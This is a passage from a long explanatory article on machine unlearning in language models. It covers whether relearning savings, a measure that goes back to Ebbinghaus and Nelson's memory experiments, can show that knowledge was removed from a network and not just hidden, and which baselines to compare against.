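# Relearning savings as a test of whether neural networks truly forget

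## Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

Machine unlearning changes a trained neural network so that it loses some of what it learned, without retraining it from scratch. A developer might want a language model to lose a private person's address, the text of a novel, or the steps for growing a dangerous virus. If the model refuses or answers wrongly when asked about the topic after unlearning, the information may be gone, or it may still be in the network without reaching the output. Psychologists had the same problem with people who could not recall a lesson. One of their solutions was to teach the lesson again and measure how much faster people learned it the second time. Researchers now run versions of that test on unlearned models.

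### How a network holds a fact

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to compute a probability for every word that might come next in a text. Training starts from random weights. For each word in the training text, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that makes that word more probable given the words before it. Suppose some of the text says that an invented person, Orla Venn, was born in Lisbon. After enough adjustments, the model assigns most of the probability to "Lisbon" when given the words "Orla Venn was born in the city of".

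Nobody can point to where this fact is stored in the weights. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposes that, inside certain layers, "keys" respond to patterns in the input and matching "values" favour the words that tend to follow those patterns. A survey, *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), treats this as one of two main hypotheses and reports a suggestion that unrelated facts may share the same keys.

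A single fact can take up very little of a model's capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates 2 bits per weight for factual knowledge. Picking one city out of twelve equally likely ones takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, so the "Lisbon" part of the fact needs roughly the capacity of one or two weights in a model that may have billions. That information is probably spread over many weights that also help store other facts.

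This is why deleting the source document does not help. *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that erasing raw data from a database does not affect what a model has already learned from it. Removing that knowledge requires changing the model's weights, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Most unlearning methods are fine-tuning with the unusual goal of making a model forget something.

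### Why and how developers remove knowledge

The first motive for removing knowledge from models was privacy. European data protection law gives people a "right to be forgotten", and *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) cites the chatbot Iruda, which drew a lawsuit in 2021 after it produced real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Copyright came next, and the standard example was models that could reproduce passages of the Harry Potter novels. The third motive is preventing misuse. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, so that developers could measure such knowledge and try to remove it.

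Developers can solve the privacy problem by training a fresh model on only the data to keep, called the retain set. The resulting never-taught model cannot have learned anything from the data to remove, called the forget set. But this requires a full training run for every request, so developers start from the original model and try to approximate the never-taught one.

The simplest approach is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the original model on questions about Orla Venn paired with the reply "I don't know". This teaches the model a new response to this kind of question, but no part of the training objective involves Lisbon.

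Gradient ascent does target the answer. Jang and colleagues flipped the sign of the ordinary training objective, so that each step makes the forget-set text less probable. In their experiments on models of 125 million to 2.7 billion weights, this protected chosen passages from extraction with little loss of general ability. But the probability of "Lisbon" can always go lower, and the updates don't shrink once the answer has become improbable. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that a model under plain gradient ascent soon loses its general usefulness and produces gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. A common remedy, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set.

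Zhang and colleagues proposed a different remedy, negative preference optimisation, or NPO. Preference training normally shows a model a better and a worse reply to the same prompt. NPO keeps only the worse one, and the forget-set answer plays that part. For a prompt *x* and answer *y* it minimises the average of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right),\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

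where *r* is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a setting. Differentiating gives the gradient-ascent push multiplied by 2*r*^β/(1+*r*^β). That factor is 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable, so the method has a brake. The brake can be a slow one. With β = 0.1, a value in common use, the push still has two thirds of its strength when the answer has become a thousand times less likely, and it takes a ten-billion-fold drop to bring it below a fifth.

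The last approach disturbs the model's internal activity rather than targeting its answers. As the network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, its activations, which later layers take as input. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from the WMDP project, fine-tunes a few layers so that forget-set text produces activations pushed in a random direction, while activations on harmless text stay close to their original values. The project's earlier version, CUT, instead used a direction representing a novice, calculated by subtracting the activations for "You are an expert" at a topic from those for "You are a novice" at it. CUT reduced one seven-billion-weight model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

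Each of these procedures specifies an output or an activation pattern and trains the network to produce it through whatever weight changes achieve this, without locating and deleting the stored fact. A small change that blocks the path from the fact to the output satisfies the objective as well as erasure does, and it disturbs less of what the developer wants to keep. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) note in *Position* that researchers even apply the word "unlearning" to filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, which leave the weights unchanged.

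### What refusals and wrong answers measure

Reports of successful unlearning mostly use two measures. The refusal rate is the share of questions on the forgotten topic that a model declines to answer, and forget-set accuracy is the share it answers correctly. Both describe how the model responds when questions are asked in a particular way. Deeb and Roger (2024) write in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that such tests measure a model's propensity to use the knowledge.

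Suppose someone asks two models where Orla Venn was born and offers twelve cities as answers. The first model's training data never included her name. Unless its developers trained it to say when it doesn't know, it picks a city, so over many such people its refusal rate is near zero and its accuracy is near one in twelve. The second is the original model after refusal training. Its refusal rate is 100% and its accuracy is zero, but "Lisbon" may be as firmly in its weights as before. On both measures, the refusing model looks more thoroughly unlearned than the model that never had the fact. A high refusal rate is mostly evidence that a model has learned to refuse. An accuracy of zero is also somewhat suspicious, because a model without the facts would guess a few answers correctly.

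Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built a case that is harder to spot than refusal, in which a model that holds the facts and a model that lacks them both give wrong answers. He invented 156 people and assigned each a birth city from a list of twelve. Two small language models learned the cities of 108 of them, and 48 of those formed the forget set. Never-taught models went through the same training without the 48. Kaleem also made deliberately suppressed models by applying NPO to the original with the lower part of the network frozen, so that only the last block of layers, or roughly the last quarter, could change. The frozen layers compute exactly what they did in the original model for every input, so whatever they encoded about the 48 people is still there.

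He then used AUROC to measure how well person-by-person accuracy scores could distinguish a suppressed model from a never-taught one. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen person scores higher under one model than a randomly chosen person does under the other, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The results were 0.52 to 0.55, and 0.51 to 0.58 when the questions were reworded. These small models learned the facts in a few passes of fine-tuning, so the numbers may not hold for large systems. But one clear case is enough to show that low accuracy alone cannot prove knowledge was removed.

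A theoretical paper, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), explains how a network can hide knowledge without removing it. It divides the network into a backbone, which computes internal activity, and a decoder, which turns that activity into words. Making the decoder unresponsive to sensitive content can bring the information about that content in the output close to zero. But the information in the internal activity depends only on the backbone, and it stays above a fixed minimum however the decoder is changed.

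### Availability and accessibility

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, observed that a person who fails to recall a word from a list may have lost the memory trace or may have failed to find it. Information is available if it is still stored, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. In the experiment, students who saw category names such as "weapons" during recall produced more of the words than students who saw blank lines. Both groups had studied in the same way, so the extra words must have been available to both. Koriat (2000) concludes more generally that people hold far more in memory than they can retrieve at any given moment.

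Language models show a similar gap even when nobody has tried to make them forget. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the source passage up to the point where the answer appears, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. A model might say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first reasoning in writing. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary model lacks a fact, and even weaker evidence after a procedure designed to produce wrong answers.

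A hint like "weapons" is a retrieval cue, which can expose information that is available but not accessible. Relearning can also expose it. Researchers train the unlearned model further, then test its knowledge of the forget set again. They measure savings, the share of learning effort spared because the learner has met the material before.

### A formal criterion for removal

Deeb and Roger define precisely what it would mean for a fact to be unavailable. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the correct year, or 1949. If history had gone the other way, the training text would have contained 1949 instead, and the developer would have trained a model on that text and then unlearned the founding year. If unlearning truly removes the answer, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two histories. They may differ because training is random,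 but no difference should depend on the year.

In symbols, let *Y* be the answer, θ the weights after ordinary training, and *U* the unlearning procedure. Then *U* fully removes the information if and only if

$$I(U(\theta),Y)=0.$$

*I* stands for mutual information, the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally likely years, the uncertainty before reading the weights is one bit. If the best possible reader of the weights always ended up 90% sure of one year, and was correct 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the weights would carry the other 0.53 bits. For Orla Venn's birthplace, with twelve equally likely cities, the starting uncertainty is 3.6 bits.

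The criterion is very demanding because, if the mutual information is zero, no question, trick prompt, inspection of the activations or further training can recover the answer better than chance, as long as the test itself does not supply the answer. It also detects failures that an accuracy test would count as successes. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the true city, but nothing in the method requires it to lower the other eleven as much. If "Lisbon" ends up much less likely than every alternative, its low probability reveals the answer. Kaleem found a similar pattern in his study, where every unlearned model gave the forgotten city a far lower probability than a never-taught model did.

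Deeb and Roger apply the criterion only to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess from what the model is supposed to keep, because facts can often be inferred from other facts. For example, anyone with a rough idea of what the WHO is can rule out most of history as its founding date. A question about the exact year still qualifies, as does one about an invented person's birthplace.

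Nobody can measure this quantity directly for a real model, because mutual information is defined over a distribution of possible answers and the weights that would result from each. A developer has only one answer and one set of weights, and Morris and colleagues note that the entropies in the formula can't be estimated from a single sample. A direct measurement would require training and unlearning a great many models, half of them on data in which the year is 1949, and then looking for any difference between the two groups across billions of weights. Morris and colleagues instead measure how much a model helps to compress a given text, which they estimate from the probabilities that the model assigns to it. This is reasonable for an ordinary model but much less helpful for an unlearned one, because the unlearning procedure has altered exactly those probabilities.

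In practice, a test has to replace the ideal reader with a particular one, such as a questioner with cues, a classifier that reads the activations, or a fine-tuning run. If that reader recovers the answer without having supplied it, the information was in the network, but if it fails, a better reader might still succeed. Deeb and Roger accept this limit in their own test, which retrains a model on some of the forgotten facts and checks whether the others come back. They take high accuracy on the others to mean that the mutual information must be high, and accuracy near chance to mean that it is probably low.

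### Forgetting examples and forgetting capabilities

So far "forgotten" has meant the loss of one fact, but developers use the word for two goals that can conflict. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) call the first goal "untraining", which means removing the influence of particular training examples so that the result matches a model trained without them. They would reserve "unlearning" for the second goal, which is to remove a whole concept or behaviour when the forget set contains only samples of it. The result should then match a model trained without any example of that behaviour. Yoon and colleagues make the same distinction but would keep "machine unlearning" for the deletion of specified data.

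Suppose Orla Venn asks a company to delete one web page that gives her birthplace, and ten other pages in the training data also give it. A model trained without that one page would still answer "Lisbon", so perfect untraining should leave the answer in place, and a model that could no longer give it would have lost too much. If the aim is instead that nobody can get her birthplace out of the model, answering "Lisbon" is a failure. The forget set must then include all eleven pages, and the never-taught model must be trained without any of them.

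Dangerous knowledge belongs to the second case. Li and colleagues deliberately withheld the WMDP questions from their unlearning method because they wanted it to remove a domain of expertise using a limited sample of related text. A model that has lost the particular papers in the forget set but can still troubleshoot a virus culture has not forgotten that expertise. Yoon and colleagues describe the same problem for a model trained on someone's worked mathematics solutions without authorisation. The model may fail every question in that collection and still keep the general problem-solving skill it learned from it.

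Even retraining may leave enough behind to recover a forgotten class. Jang (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to restore supposedly deleted information in image classifiers after 12 unlearning methods, and succeeded to a high degree with most of them. The same happened with models retrained without the forget set when retraining began from a network that had already learned general visual features elsewhere, because those features were enough to bring the class back. Such a model meets the standard of untraining, since it was never trained on the examples, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted the capability removed.

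The mutual-information criterion suits unguessable facts but does not extend easily to skills. The question of how to write a computer program has no single answer *Y*, and a model can often rebuild a missing piece of a skill from the pieces that remain. Deeb and Roger say that their test does not cover capabilities because it is hard to divide coding into parts such that learning some of them does not help with the others. Researchers can still measure how much training a model needs to relearn a skill. But a model that relearns programming quickly may be drawing on what it once learned about programming or on everything else it knows, and only a comparison with a model that never learned to program can distinguish these explanations.

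## Relearning as a measure of memory in people and early networks

In 1879 and 1880 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus spent seven months memorising lists of nonsense syllables and then, after a delay, memorising them again. He wanted to know how much a person retains over time, and in his book *Memory* (1885) he introduced savings as the measure.

### Ebbinghaus's procedure

Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, reconstructed Ebbinghaus's procedure from his book and an earlier manuscript to repeat it. Ebbinghaus tested only himself. He had tried learning verses from Byron's *Don Juan*, but he found their meanings too varied for accurate measurement, so he invented nonsense syllables. Each list had eight rows of thirteen syllables. He read a row softly aloud again and again, at 0.4 seconds per syllable, and occasionally tried to recite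 it from memory. When he hesitated, he read on to the end and started again. Once he had recited the row correctly twice, he rested for 15 seconds and went on to the next.

After a delay of between 20 minutes and 31 days, he learned the same list again to the same standard. His measure was

$$\text{savings}=\frac{\text{first learning time}-\text{relearning time}}{\text{first learning time}}.$$

The formula works for repetitions as well as for time. If a row takes 25 repetitions at first and 20 a day later, the learner has saved 5 out of 25, or 20%. A row that takes as many repetitions as before gives 0%, and a row the learner still knows perfectly gives 100%. Because the second session presents all the material again, only the speed of relearning is evidence of retention, not correct recitation at the end.

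Joeri Dros was the only subject of the replication. He spent about 70 hours learning and relearning 69 lists of Dutch nonsense syllables. The table gives both men's savings in percent.

| Delay | Ebbinghaus, by time | Dros, by repetitions | Dros, by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58.2 | 47.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 hour | 44.2 | 37.3 | 33.5 |
| 9 hours | 35.8 | 27.6 | 27.1 |
| 1 day | 33.7 | 31.7 | 31.5 |
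| 2 days | 27.8 | 23.0 | 23.9 |
| 6 days | 25.4 | 16.8 | 18.4 |
| 31 days | 21.1 | 4.1 | 9.0 |

Both men forgot quickly at first and then more slowly. Ebbinghaus lost over 40% within 20 minutes, but his savings fell only from 28% to 21% between the second day and the thirty-first. Murre and Dros think the curve probably has a real bump at 24 hours, which some researchers attribute to sleep.

The one clear difference from Ebbinghaus's results is at 31 days, when Dros saved far less. He also saved less than the two subjects of an earlier German replication, who saved 20% and 26%. The schedule partly explains this. Dros had to learn all the 31-day lists near the start of the experiment, and his learning slowed by an average of 2.67 seconds per list per day. Over 31 days that adds about 83 seconds to a list that had originally taken him 28 minutes. Murre and Dros suggest that fatigue or interference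 from earlier lists caused the slowdown. Correcting for it raises their estimate of his 31-day savings from 4.1% to 13.7%, which is still low.

The formula always compares a learner with his earlier self, so if his learning speed changes between the two sessions, the savings change too, however much he has remembered. The method also works poorly for very easy material. If a row takes one reading to learn, it also takes one reading to relearn, so the comparison cannot show whether the learner forgot it in between.

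### Savings as a "pure" measure

Psychologists largely dropped Ebbinghaus's method after a few decades. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, argue that the field gave up a valuable measure, because savings does not depend on how well someone first learned the material.

Their proof is short. Suppose that a memory gains strength at a constant rate ν while someone studies, and that reaching the standard takes a time *L*. Its strength is then ν*L*. After a delay *t*, only a fraction *f*(*t*) of that strength remains. Relearning for a time *L<sub>t</sub>* has to make up the difference, so

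$$\nu L=\nu L\,f(t)+\nu L_t.$$

Dividing by ν*L* and rearranging gives

$$\frac{L-L_t}{L}=f(t).$$

The left side is Ebbinghaus's savings, and the right side is the fraction of the memory that survived. The initial strength cancels out, so savings do not depend on it, whereas a drop in ordinary recall scores does. If recall falls from 80% to 40% for one list and from 40% to 20% for another, the first seems to have lost twice as much, but both have lost half of what was there, and savings would be 50% for each.

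The proof assumes that strength grows linearly with study time. Murre and Chessa tested this on another of Ebbinghaus's experiments, in which he read lists a fixed number of times on one day and then learned them fully on the next. Learning on the second day took 1,270 seconds with no earlier readings and 454 seconds after 64 readings. One reading of the whole set took about 40 seconds, and savings after a day were 33.7%, so each reading should have cut the next day's learning time by about 13.5 seconds. That prediction, which they did not fit to the data, explains 99.75% of the variation in the relearning times.

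So the assumption looks reasonable for Ebbinghaus and his syllables, but it need not hold elsewhere. Suppose someone gains the first 80% of the required strength in ten repetitions and needs another ten for the last 20%. If the memory then fades to 80% of its strength, relearning takes ten repetitions, compared with the original twenty. Savings are 50%, although 80% of the memory remains. The proof also assumes the same rate ν in both sessions, but Dros's rate differed between them.

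### Nelson's changed pairs

In 1971, Thomas Nelson introduced a design that avoids comparing people with their earlier selves, and he applied it to unrecognised material in *Detecting Small Amounts of Information in Memory* (1978). *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) describes the design.

Nelson's participants learned number–noun pairs until they could recall each noun from its number. In a later session, he tested them on recall and also on recognition, which can reveal pairs that a person cannot produce but can still pick out. He then kept some of the pairs they had missed on both tests unchanged and shuffled the numbers and nouns in the others. For example, if someone had missed 44–BOOK, 17–DOCTOR, 96–CHAIR and 95–CAMP, the relearning list might keep 17–DOCTOR and 95–CAMP but replace the other two with 96–BOOK and 44–CHAIR. After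 studying the new list, participants recalled more of the unchanged pairs than the shuffled ones, so some memory of the unchanged pairs must have survived even though neither test had detected it.

Earlier studies had suggested that recognition was more sensitive than savings, and Groninger and Groninger suspected that Nelson's procedure had put recognition at a disadvantage. His participants had practised by recalling the nouns, and he also measured savings by recall. People tend to do better when a test matches the way they practised.

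They therefore reversed the bias. Thirty-five students learned 20 number-noun pairs by recognising the right noun among five, and came back after two, three or four weeks. By then, recall failed for over 80% of the pairs. For the recognition test, the students had to match all 20 numbers with all 20 nouns on a single sheet. This format was chosen because showing the correct noun beside a few wrong ones might have strengthened a faint memory before relearning began.

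The students then saw each pair, unchanged or changed, once for five seconds. Among the pairs that they had neither recalled nor recognised earlier, they then recalled 38.3% of the unchanged ones and 25.3% of the changed ones. For pairs that they had recognised but not recalled, the figures were 60% and 27%. Savings appeared despite the bias against them, and were larger for the recognised pairs, which the students probably remembered better. This is good evidence for savings below the level of recognition, although a difference of 13 percentage points across hundreds of pairs does not show which individual pairs a student had retained.

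Groninger and Groninger offer two explanations. A faint memory may have needed only a little strengthening to become usable, or seeing the pair again may have brought back a link the student had once invented. Someone who had learned 49–MONEY by thinking of the gold rush of 1849 might not recall the gold rush from the number alone, but might remember it on seeing the number and word together.

### MacLeod's pictures and words

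The surviving memory need not be of the exact words. *The Six R's of Remembering* describes an experiment from MacLeod's 1976 dissertation in which people learned numbers paired with English or French words. Weeks later he gave them the pairs they had forgotten, either unchanged or in translation, along with some new pairs. People who had forgotten 27–maison relearned 27–house as easily as they would have relearned the original, so they seem to have kept the word's meaning.

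In *Forgotten but Not Gone* (1988), MacLeod extended the method to pictures. Across a series of experiments, he found savings for words, line drawings and photographs. Like Nelson, he found them for items that people had failed to recognise. The savings appeared when the final test after relearning was recall, but not when it was recognition. Since recognition requires less retrieval than recall, MacLeod took this to suggest that relearning helps people to retrieve a memory as well as to store it.

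Groninger and Groninger got a different result. Their students also took a recognition test after relearning, and it showed savings of similar size, with 46.0% correct for unchanged pairs and 33.7% for changed ones. The studies used different materials and procedures, so it is hard to say why their results differed. Savings that do not appear on one kind of final test may still appear on another.

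### What the changed pairs control for

If Nelson had given people only their old pairs and they had learned them faster than before, they might have remembered the pairs or become better at learning pairs in general. Murre and Chessa list this "learning to learn" among the reasons Nelson later gave for the decline of the savings method. Beginners keep improving for some time because they are getting used to the task, so Ebbinghaus practised at length before starting his experiment.

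Familiarity could also explain faster relearning. A person who has seen the number 17 and the word DOCTOR many times may find any pair containing them easier to learn, even with no memory that they belonged together. Comparing old pairs with new numbers and nouns would not rule this out. In Nelson's design, the changed pairs contain equally familiar numbers and nouns, and the same person learns both kinds of pair in the same session with the same amount of practice, so only the association between number and noun differs.

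Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021) describe a test of relearning in *Two case studies of very long-term retention*. The psychologist Richard Atkinson had learned fixed sequences of adjectives for his doctoral experiments in 1954. Sixty-seven years later, he learned two lists of those adjectives, each half in the original order and half scrambled. Over 15 rounds, he correctly anticipated an average of 2.9 words in the original order and 1.6 in the scrambled order, without realising that the words came from his dissertation. With one person and two lists, the difference could be due to chance, and Maxcey and colleagues call the result anecdotal. But familiarity with the adjectives cannot explain it, because both halves used adjectives from the same experiment.

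Denis Cousineau, the subject of the second case, spent 74 hours in 1998 and 1999 searching displays for particular unfamiliar shapes. When he resumed the task 22 years later, he was about as fast as he had been in his twelfth session. He then searched for shapes he had never seen, and was also faster than he had been as a beginner, though he still had to learn to search for them efficiently. Some of his apparent savings therefore came from general experience with the task rather than from memory of the shapes.

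If 96–CHAIR has left a faint trace, that trace may interfere with learning the changed pair 96–BOOK. The unchanged pairs would then look better partly because the changed ones were unusually hard to learn. The difference would still be evidence of memory, since interference requires a surviving trace, but it would overstate how much relearning the memory had saved. Experiments with competing pairs can measure this interference separately.

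The same reservation applies to a recent use of the method. Hupbach and Olcaysoy Okten (2026), in *When does the forgetting of trait-implying behaviors affect subsequent person impressions?*, showed people faces with descriptions of behaviour that implied a character trait, and told them to remember some and forget others. The 119 participants in the first experiment then learned a trait word for each face. They recalled more words that fitted the earlier behaviour than words that contradicted it, and the instruction to forget did not detectably change this advantage. In a separate experiment, the same instruction did reduce recall of the behaviours. So people can lose access to a description while the impression it left still affects what they learn next. But the comparison words were opposites of the implied traits and may have been harder to learn, which could explain some of the advantage.

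### When savings and lasting memory come apart

In a typical study of relearning in movement, people reach towards a target while a computer shows a cursor whose path is rotated 30 degrees from their hand's true direction. They gradually learn to compensate. The experimenter then removes the rotation until the compensation disappears, a stage called washout, and brings the rotation back to see whether people adapt faster than they did the first time.

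People may relearn faster because they remember a strategy. A person who remembers to aim to one side can correct most of the error at once, even if the automatic adjustment they developed through practice is gone. This is still memory of the earlier session, but it may not be the kind the experimenter meant to measure.

Hadjiosif, Morehead and Smith (2023), in *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning*, found savings that came from neither a strategy nor a lasting memory of the movement. They inserted one-minute pauses into the training. Any compensation that remained on the first movement after a pause must have lasted at least a minute, while the part that had disappeared was short-lived. This let them track the two parts separately through learning, washout and relearning.

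By about the tenth movement, 40 people had made 63% of the full correction on first learning and 82% on relearning. All of the improvement was in the short-lived part, which rose from 22% to 52%. The part that survived the pauses was about 10 percentage points lower on relearning. But in another experiment, with 25 people, this durable part predicted how much compensation each person retained the next day (a correlation of 0.71), while the short-lived part predicted none of it. When Hadjiosif and colleagues told people in a further experiment to stop using any strategy and aim straight at the target, they still found savings in the automatic adjustment.

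They think the first session made people faster at producing a temporary correction, without leaving a stored correction to recall. They accept that lasting memories may also contribute to savings, particularly when people use strategies. But the result undermines the usual inference that faster relearning means what someone learned has survived. Training can change how readily a learner adapts, and in principle this could happen in a neural network too.

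The experiments also show that behaviour can look nearly normal while some of the learning remains. After 40 washout movements, around the point where many previous studies had stopped, overall compensation had fallen to about 5% of its earlier level. Yet about 25% of the durable part remained, and a short-lived adjustment in the opposite direction was cancelling it out. A thin layer of new training might hide knowledge in an unlearned model in much the same way. Both parts returned to their starting level only after the longer washout of 800 movements.

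How people unlearn a movement also matters. Kitago, Ryan and colleagues (2013), in *Unlearning versus savings in visuomotor adaptation*, trained 40 people on a 30-degree rotation and divided them into four groups. One group sat idle for about 12 minutes. The other three made 200 more movements with accurate feedback, no visual feedback, or a false display that made every movement look perfectly aimed.

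All three groups that kept moving returned to their original behaviour. When the rotation came back, the groups that had moved without feedback or with the false display showed no measurable savings, and the group that had received accurate feedback showed borderline savings. The idle group showed strong savings, but it had also kept some of its compensation. Kitago and colleagues conclude that different ways of reaching the same behaviour can have very different effects on the underlying memory. Each group had ten people, so the missing savings are weaker evidence than the strong effect in the idle group, and a larger study might find small savings.

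### The first use in neural networks

Savings entered research on neural networks through a debate about unintended forgetting. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums that involved adding one. Once it answered them all correctly, they trained it on 17 sums that involved adding two, without repeating the first set. The network soon stopped answering the first set correctly. At the start of the second round, it even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. People also forget when they learn competing material, but usually much less abruptly. McCloskey and Cohen therefore saw the result as a serious problem for networks as models of human memory.

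Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg replied in the same year with *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* They used Ebbinghaus's measure, retraining a network on the material it had apparently lost. The network relearned the material quickly, so it had kept more of its earlier learning than its wrong answers suggested.

These two results are compatible. A network gives whichever answer its weights favour most, so fairly small changes to the weights can make every answer wrong. The new weights may still be close to weights that produce the right answers, in which case a little more training is enough to recover them. But fast relearning alone does not show that the network had kept those particular sums, because learning any set of sums might help it learn others faster. Nelson used changed pairs to address the same problem in people.

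Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, applied a similar control to a language model with 1.5 billion weights. In separate runs, Zhou trained the model on an invented fact, on the same name and answer equally often but never together, or on a wrong answer to the same question. Each version was then trained on a stream of new facts, which made it partly forget the old ones. Finally, Zhou retrained each version on the original fact and tracked the odds it gave to the correct answer against seven alternatives.

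On average over the early updates, those odds grew by a factor about 1.2 times as large when the model had learned the fact as when it had seen only the parts. The advantage appeared in all three repetitions. Learning a wrong answer gave no such advantage, so practice with the question does not seem to explain it. By a rougher calculation, restoring a fact the model had once learned took about 18% fewer updates than teaching it one it had never seen.

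However, the model had not completely forgotten the facts. When relearning began, the odds of the correct answer were about 1.5 times as high if the model had once learned it as if it had not. The savings remained after a statistical adjustment for this head start, but Zhou could not find a training method that cleanly removed the head start itself. Training on wrong answers at a higher learning rate almost eliminated the gap between the two versions, but only because both had stopped working.

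## Choosing what to compare the unlearned model with

The model needed only about four updates on one of Zhou's invented facts, which it had never seen before, to give the correct answer a probability of 90% among the eight possible ones. If someone unlearned such a fact and it returned after four updates, that speed would not prove that the fact had stayed in the weights, because the model learns any new fact of this kind about as quickly.

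Deeb and Roger call the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with using relearning time to judge unlearning. A count of training steps or examples does not show whether the knowledge was hidden or removed. The count also depends on settings the tester chooses, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The tester needs to know how fast the same network would learn the material if unlearning had removed it completely. Testers cannot observe that speed directly, so they have to estimate it from another case of learning.

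### First learning and new facts

Ebbinghaus compared each relearning session with his own first session. The equivalent for a network is the original model's training record, which covers the same material and requires no extra work. But the original model started from random weights and had to learn language while it learned the facts. The unlearned model already has its language ability, so it would learn almost anything faster than the original model did.

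In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition networks on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate children adopted abroad. Networks that began with German reached 80% accuracy on French in 30% fewer updates than networks that began with French. Comparing them with networks learning French from scratch would therefore show savings of 30%, even though they had no earlier training in French.

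Testers also can't easily tell when a language model first learned a fact. The fact may have appeared in many documents scattered through pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, and no record shows how many updates the model needed to learn it. Comparing relearning with first learning makes sense only if the tester taught the model the facts in a separate stage and can repeat the same settings.

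A tester can instead teach the unlearned model some unrelated new facts and compare how long it takes to learn those with how long it takes to relearn the old ones. Because the same network learns both sets, neither its general skill at learning nor general damage from unlearning can explain a difference in speed. This comparison is easy to run, but the two sets contain different facts, and unlike Nelson's changed pairs, it does not control for familiarity with the names in them.

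Zhou found a saving of about 0.69 updates by comparing the unlearned model with a model that had seen the name and answer separately. Zhou used a pool of 192 unseen facts only to express this saving as a percentage, 18%. In one of the three repetitions, the uncertainty range for this percentage included zero.

When the unlearning targets a capability, there may be no suitable new material for comparison. For example, it would be hard to find a field absent from the model's training data that is as difficult as virology and as closely connected to the rest of the model's knowledge.

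### Models that never had the knowledge

A model that was never taught the facts learns the same material as the unlearned model and starts with similar general knowledge. Comparing the two controls for how hard the facts are to learn and how much background knowledge helps.

Experiments on image models show how much the choice of comparison can affect the conclusion. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Under one relearning attack, classifiers retrained without the forgotten class went from 0% accuracy on it to between 20% and 89%. Classifiers unlearned with a method called SCRUB reached between 1% and 65%. Someone who tested only the SCRUB models might take their recovery as evidence of hidden knowledge, even though the retrained models, which lacked that knowledge, recovered at least as well.

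*UNO* (2025) makes the same comparison for image generators, counting how often they produce the forgotten kind of image after some relearning. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced the forgotten digit less often than the never-taught model. On celebrity photographs, every unlearned model produced the forgotten attribute more often than the never-taught model, and only this result is a sign of hidden knowledge.

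The never-taught model may also have had less varied training than the unlearned one, and variety alone could speed up learning. Plantinga and colleagues controlled for this by adding a group of networks that had learned English and then French. Networks that had learned German and then lost it while learning French relearned German to 70% accuracy in 12.8% fewer steps than this group, and in 14.3% fewer steps than networks that had only learned French. Having any earlier language therefore saved only about 2% of the steps, and nearly all the remaining savings came from having learned German.

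For a language model, leaving out the forget set usually means finding and removing every document that teaches the topic from the pretraining data, then training a new model on what remains. Deeb and Roger consider this impractical at the scale of real pretraining data, as do Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Outside testers often have neither the data nor the computing power. *UNO* omits the comparison for its largest dataset because training the generator for that dataset from scratch would have taken too much computation.

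Mistakes in filtering can also bias the result. If the filter misses relevant documents, the comparison model learns some of the topic and later picks it up quickly, so an unlearned model with hidden knowledge may seem to have forgotten the topic. If the filter removes too much, the comparison model lacks related knowledge and learns slowly, so an unlearned model that has truly lost the topic may seem to have kept it.

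A never-taught model is easy to get when the facts are invented, because it is the model before it was fine-tuned on them. Deeb and Roger trained such a model on some of their invented birthdays and tested it on the others. It got at most 31.2% right, where guessing among four options gives 25%, so learning some birthdays gave little help with the rest. But they found that facts added by fine-tuning can be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, so an unlearning method that works on invented facts may not work on real ones.

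### Matching a never-taught model's outputs

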